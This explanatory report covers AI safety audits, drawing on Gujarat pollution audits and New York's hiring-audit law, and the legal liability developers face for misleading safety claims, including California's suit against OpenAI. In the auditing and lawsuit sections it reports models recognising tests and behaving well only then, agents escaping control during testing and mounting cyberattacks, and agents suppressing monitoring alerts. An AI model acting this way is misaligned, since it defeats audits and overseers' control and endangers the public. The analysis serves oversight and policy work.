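The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the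 law.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. Stricter enforcement might get more employers to publish audits, but officials will still have to find out how managers use each tool to determine which employers the law covers.

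### What carries over to AI developers

Re-checks like those in Gujarat would work well for checking factual claims about a developer. A second auditor can inspect the same logs to see whether a filter was running, or repeat a test to see whether the developer reported its score correctly. If the first auditor invented a result or skipped the work, the second has a good chance of finding out.

Unlike pollution, alignment can't be measured directly. In Gujarat, the re-checks used the same methods at the same outlets, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. A second auditor who repeats an alignment test can confirm that the first reported the score honestly. But if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, both auditors will get the same misleading score.

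Gujarat's plants had a similar advantage, since they knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Unannounced re-checks made that advance notice much less useful. Surprise inspections would make it harder for an AI company to tidy up its records, but they wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test by its contents.

This also makes it difficult to pay auditors for accuracy. A scheme could reward two auditors for reaching the same verdict on a model's alignment, but each would then have a reason to guess what the other would say. An auditor who reported a subtle problem that the other had missed might lose money.

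Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for an alternative, in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. An overseer of AI audits could plant a flaw in a copy of a model, as researchers do in auditing games, and pay auditors according to how often they find such flaws. This would test an auditor's skill and effort without anyone having to know whether the original model is aligned. But auditors who are good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding natural ones.

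The small number of frontier developers is another difference. Auditors in Gujarat submitted thousands of readings, so re-checking 20% of them gave a dishonest auditor plenty of chances to be caught. If re-checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n false results gets a re-check is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

For ten false readings, this chance is 89%. An AI auditor might complete only three large audits a year, and if all three were false, the chance would be 49%. A scheme for frontier AI should therefore re-check part of every audit.

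New York's experience is relevant to drafting AI audit laws. If developers can decide for themselves whether a law applies, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes no audit is exempt or breaking the law. Illinois largely avoids this problem by basing coverage on annual revenue, which is much easier to verify than how much weight a manager gives a score. A public register of the developers that must be audited, with due dates, would show which reports were missing.

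### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies deal with different pressures on auditors, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Evidence from Gujarat | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | Fear of losing the client's money | Worked as part of the package | Auditors may still depend on the company for access |
| Assignment by a third party | Competition to be lenient | Worked as part of the package | There are few qualified auditors |
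| Re-audits | Temptation to invent results or skip work | Worked as part of the package, with some sign of a separate effect | A repeated alignment test can repeat the same mistake |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the client | Not tested | Bans may discourage scarce experts |
| Auditor liability | Indifference to being wrong | Not tested | Small auditors could not pay for a large disaster |
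| Insurers as payers | The developer's control over the fee | Not tested | Insurers do not bear the whole loss |

A pooled fund need not be very expensive. Annual audits of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $9 million at $1 million each, which is roughly the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The developers could pay for the fund through a compulsory levy. The fund's managers should set fees high enough to cover careful work, since Gujarat's old prices did not.

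Money is only part of the problem. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the fear of losing future access still influenced how the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote their report. A pooled fund would not have removed that fear. Having a third party assign auditors, and giving those auditors a legal right of access, would do more.

Random assignment makes it hard for a company to influence which auditor it gets, but it requires several suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Frontier AI has far fewer, and an overseer would have to exclude any with close ties to the developer. The remaining auditors would need time to understand the company, so reassigning them every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors need this kind of initial learning.

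Limiting how long an auditor may serve the same client is a milder version of the same idea. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, and its auditors still misreported. When Congress reformed American company audits in 2002, it rejected compulsory rotation even though three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour. Rotation can stop an auditor from becoming too close to one company, but if every company still chooses its next auditor, auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient.

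Cooling-off periods, like the 12-month ban that California dropped from AB 1405, address a conflict of interest that a pooled fund would not remove, because an auditor paid a fixed public fee could still hope for a much higher salary at the developer. A short ban covering only the people who lead an audit would probably be a reasonable compromise.

Auditors already have a reason to avoid reports their clients dislike, and making them liable would also give them a reason to avoid false ones. But the victims would have to show that the auditor had been careless, which would be difficult if no known test could have revealed the problem. Auditors might also respond by hedging every conclusion or refusing to work for the riskiest developers. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification, but that threat had little effect when hardly anyone re-measured their readings. Liability would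 have the same weakness if nobody examined an auditor's work until after a disaster.

Insurers would want honest audits, but the cap on their payouts limits what they would spend on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit reduces the chance of a disaster by one percentage point and the insurer would pay out at most $100 million. The audit saves the insurer $1 million on average, so that is the most it should be willing to pay. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the same audit is worth $100 million to society, but the insurer would have no financial reason to buy it for $5 million. Developers could also look for an insurer with undemanding auditors, so insurers' money would be more useful in a common fund than paid to auditors they chose themselves.

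## What happens to a developer whose safety claims prove misleading?

An auditor can report a misleading safety claim but cannot fine the developer. Regulators, state attorneys general and courts can impose fines, mostly under laws that predate today's AI companies. The developer may also lose the trust of customers, insurers and investors.

### What each law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has used much the same test for deception since 1983. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

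A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so the FTC can act against an untested claim without proving it false. This standard comes close to defining safety-washing as a gap between a claim and the evidence for it.

Rule 10b-5, securities law's general ban on fraud in share dealing, forbids an "untrue statement of a material fact" and omissions that make other statements misleading. Investors who sue under it must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused them a loss. The law is stricter about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. If one contains a material falsehood, buyers can recover their losses from the company without showing that it knew. Anthropic became exposed to such claims when it went public on 19 November 2026. OpenAI does not plan to go public until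 next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as the danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A false claim about how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers would therefore normally fall outside the law.

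| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Is knowledge or recklessness required? | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | No | Usually no fine for a first offence; over $50,000 for each violation of an earlier order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors or the securities regulator | Yes | Investors' losses, or fines |
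| Rules on registration statements | Investors | Not for the company itself | Investors' losses |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | No, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

### Three statements about one model

Suppose a developer announces, "Our biological-weapons filters ran on every platform all year," but its logs show that they did not. This is the easiest kind of statement to challenge. SB 53 applies because the statement concerns the management of catastrophic risk, and the dispute would be about whether the developer had good reason to believe it. An executive who had asked engineers to check each platform would have a much better defence than one who had assumed the filters were on. Under consumer law, the FTC presumes that customers care about a company's express claims.

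The claim "Testing shows that this is our best-aligned model yet" is harder to challenge. The developer could defend it by producing tests in which the model beat its predecessors. But the claim might still mislead if the developer had omitted tests with the opposite result, or if the tests covered only conversation and customers were buying an agent. The developer would reply that "aligned" has no settled meaning. The outcome would probably depend on internal records showing which tests the developer ran and why it published only some of them.

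The third statement, "We take safety extremely seriously," is what American courts call puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A lawsuit based on it alone would almost certainly fail. A developer that wants to avoid liability can therefore replace the first statement with the third, although the first is far more useful to an auditor.

### Opinions, predictions and claims no one can test

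Calling a claim an opinion gives a company some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Anthropic's estimate in February that one catastrophic risk was "very low" is an opinion. A critic could cite METR's finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported the estimate, but Anthropic could answer that it had let METR publish the criticism.

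A broken promise is not necessarily a deception, so anyone who sued over Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause would want evidence of what its managers intended in 2023. SB 53 goes further by penalising large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Forecasts to investors also get special protection if the company adds meaningful warnings, though the statutory version does not cover initial public offerings.

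Claims that nobody can test are hard to prove false. No investor could show that a model would deceive its users in a situation that has not yet arisen. The FTC's rule on evidence is more useful for such claims, because the agency can ask what basis the company had for its confidence. A developer can avoid even that question by saying only that it "believes" or "hopes" its model is safe.

### Earlier cases over exaggerated AI claims

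Regulators have acted against several smaller companies for overstating what their AI could do. In March 2024, the US securities regulator fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests on general writing found it was 53% accurate.

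Two cases involved claims closer to safety. The FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe hallucinations (invented statements) below one in 100,000, which the state alleged was likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures.

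To show with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find none, by the 3/n rule. A regulator can ask whether the company checked that many, but a claim that a model is "trustworthy" doesn't imply any particular amount of testing.

These cases ended in settlements, so no court established a legal standard for AI safety claims. None of the cases concerned a frontier developer's alignment claims. That may change. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though the investigation could end without a case.

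### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of both unsafe conduct and misleading statements. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents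 had already escaped.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and that the potential harm outweighed the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state could win on nuisance without proving that any statement was misleading, so such a verdict would provide little evidence about safety-washing.

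The state's strongest deception claim probably concerns OpenAI's alleged promise of constant oversight, because a court can compare that promise with the company's monitoring records. OpenAI might point out that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Bonta answers that it coupled those warnings with assurances about its safeguards.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

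Bonta disputes this. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

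The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it found ten misleading statements and counted each once, the two named defendants would owe $50,000 in total, but courts can count far more violations than that. In an earlier California case about pelvic implants, the courts counted misleading brochures and other communications separately, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, having to change its testing could still matter more than the penalty.

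### Other lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The state's Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while disregarding experts' warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states sued in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product.

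In November, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, under the same California law that Bonta used. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), instead opens by accepting the companies' warnings as true. It quotes executives on the danger of catastrophe and argues that companies which know this must stop. A developer can therefore be sued over its frankest warnings as well as for overstating its models' safety.

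### Employees, contracts and insurance

Outsiders often need an employee to tell them that a claim is false. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, including a misleading statement, to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

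SB 53's list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have no clear protection under this part of the law. This is a serious gap, given the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

Developers that sell to the US government face a larger financial risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and the former employee who sued received $2.61 million of that. A developer that promised a government department a particular safeguard could face a similar case if it misrepresented that safeguard.

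A company can also lose its insurance by making a false statement. In California, an insurer can rescind a policy if the customer concealed something material, even by accident. A developer that falsely told its insurer that its filters ran on every platform might find after a disaster that it was uninsured. Even a valid policy may be too small to cover the losses. According to the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

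Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure. In November, months after disclosing its models' breaches and the gap in its biological-weapons filters, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81 billion. Investors may have given Anthropic credit for its openness or may not have cared much about the incidents. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.001% of the amount raised.

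### Could penalties make companies say less?

If a company can get into trouble for a claim, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer claims. Imagine a developer that is 90% sure its filters ran everywhere. Announcing this would bring in $5 million of business, but a false announcement would cost $60 million in penalties and legal fees. The expected cost is:

0.1 × $60 million = $6 million

The developer keeps quiet, although the claim is probably true. If it checked its logs and cut the chance of error to 2%, the expected cost would fall to $1.2 million and the announcement would be worth making. Liability can therefore encourage companies either to check their claims or to say nothing, depending partly on how much checking costs. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements encourages them to check.

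Economists have studied the same problem in greenwashing. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models a company that can publicise its environmental successes and hide its failures, and activists who may audit it and punish it for hiding them. Under some conditions, the threat of punishment makes the company disclose less. This depends partly on how well the company knows its own record, so *Greenwash* makes a case for encouraging systems that track environmental performance. For AI developers, the equivalent would be reliable logs of where safeguards run.

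People who study corporate climate policy call deliberate silence "greenhushing". In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter of the companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey does not show that fear of penalties was the reason. More encouragingly, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) found that among 4,750 companies in 45 countries, the more environmentally damaging ones were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly where they faced more outside scrutiny. Their study was observational, so scrutiny may not have caused the difference.

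Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. This gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to be cautious about disclosing more. In September, the company had promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it was unsure how important they were. If courts treat such disclosures mainly as admissions, other developers will be less willing to make them. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents, and a company should still be liable for a misleading assurance even if it was candid about something else.

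One proposed answer is to make disclosure compulsory, so that developers can't protect themselves by saying nothing. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

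Compulsory disclosure can change what organisations do. When larger water companies in Massachusetts had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality, violations of drinking-water standards fell by 30% to 44%, according to Bennear and Olmstead (2008). But those reports covered contaminants with numerical limits, and AI developers have no agreed measure of alignment to report.

Companies can also bury important facts in a mandatory document. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that range from ordinary business problems to the end of humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger considerably. A rule would leave less room for this if it required developers to report specific facts, such as how many times they ran each test, which tests they left out, and when each safeguard was switched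 off.
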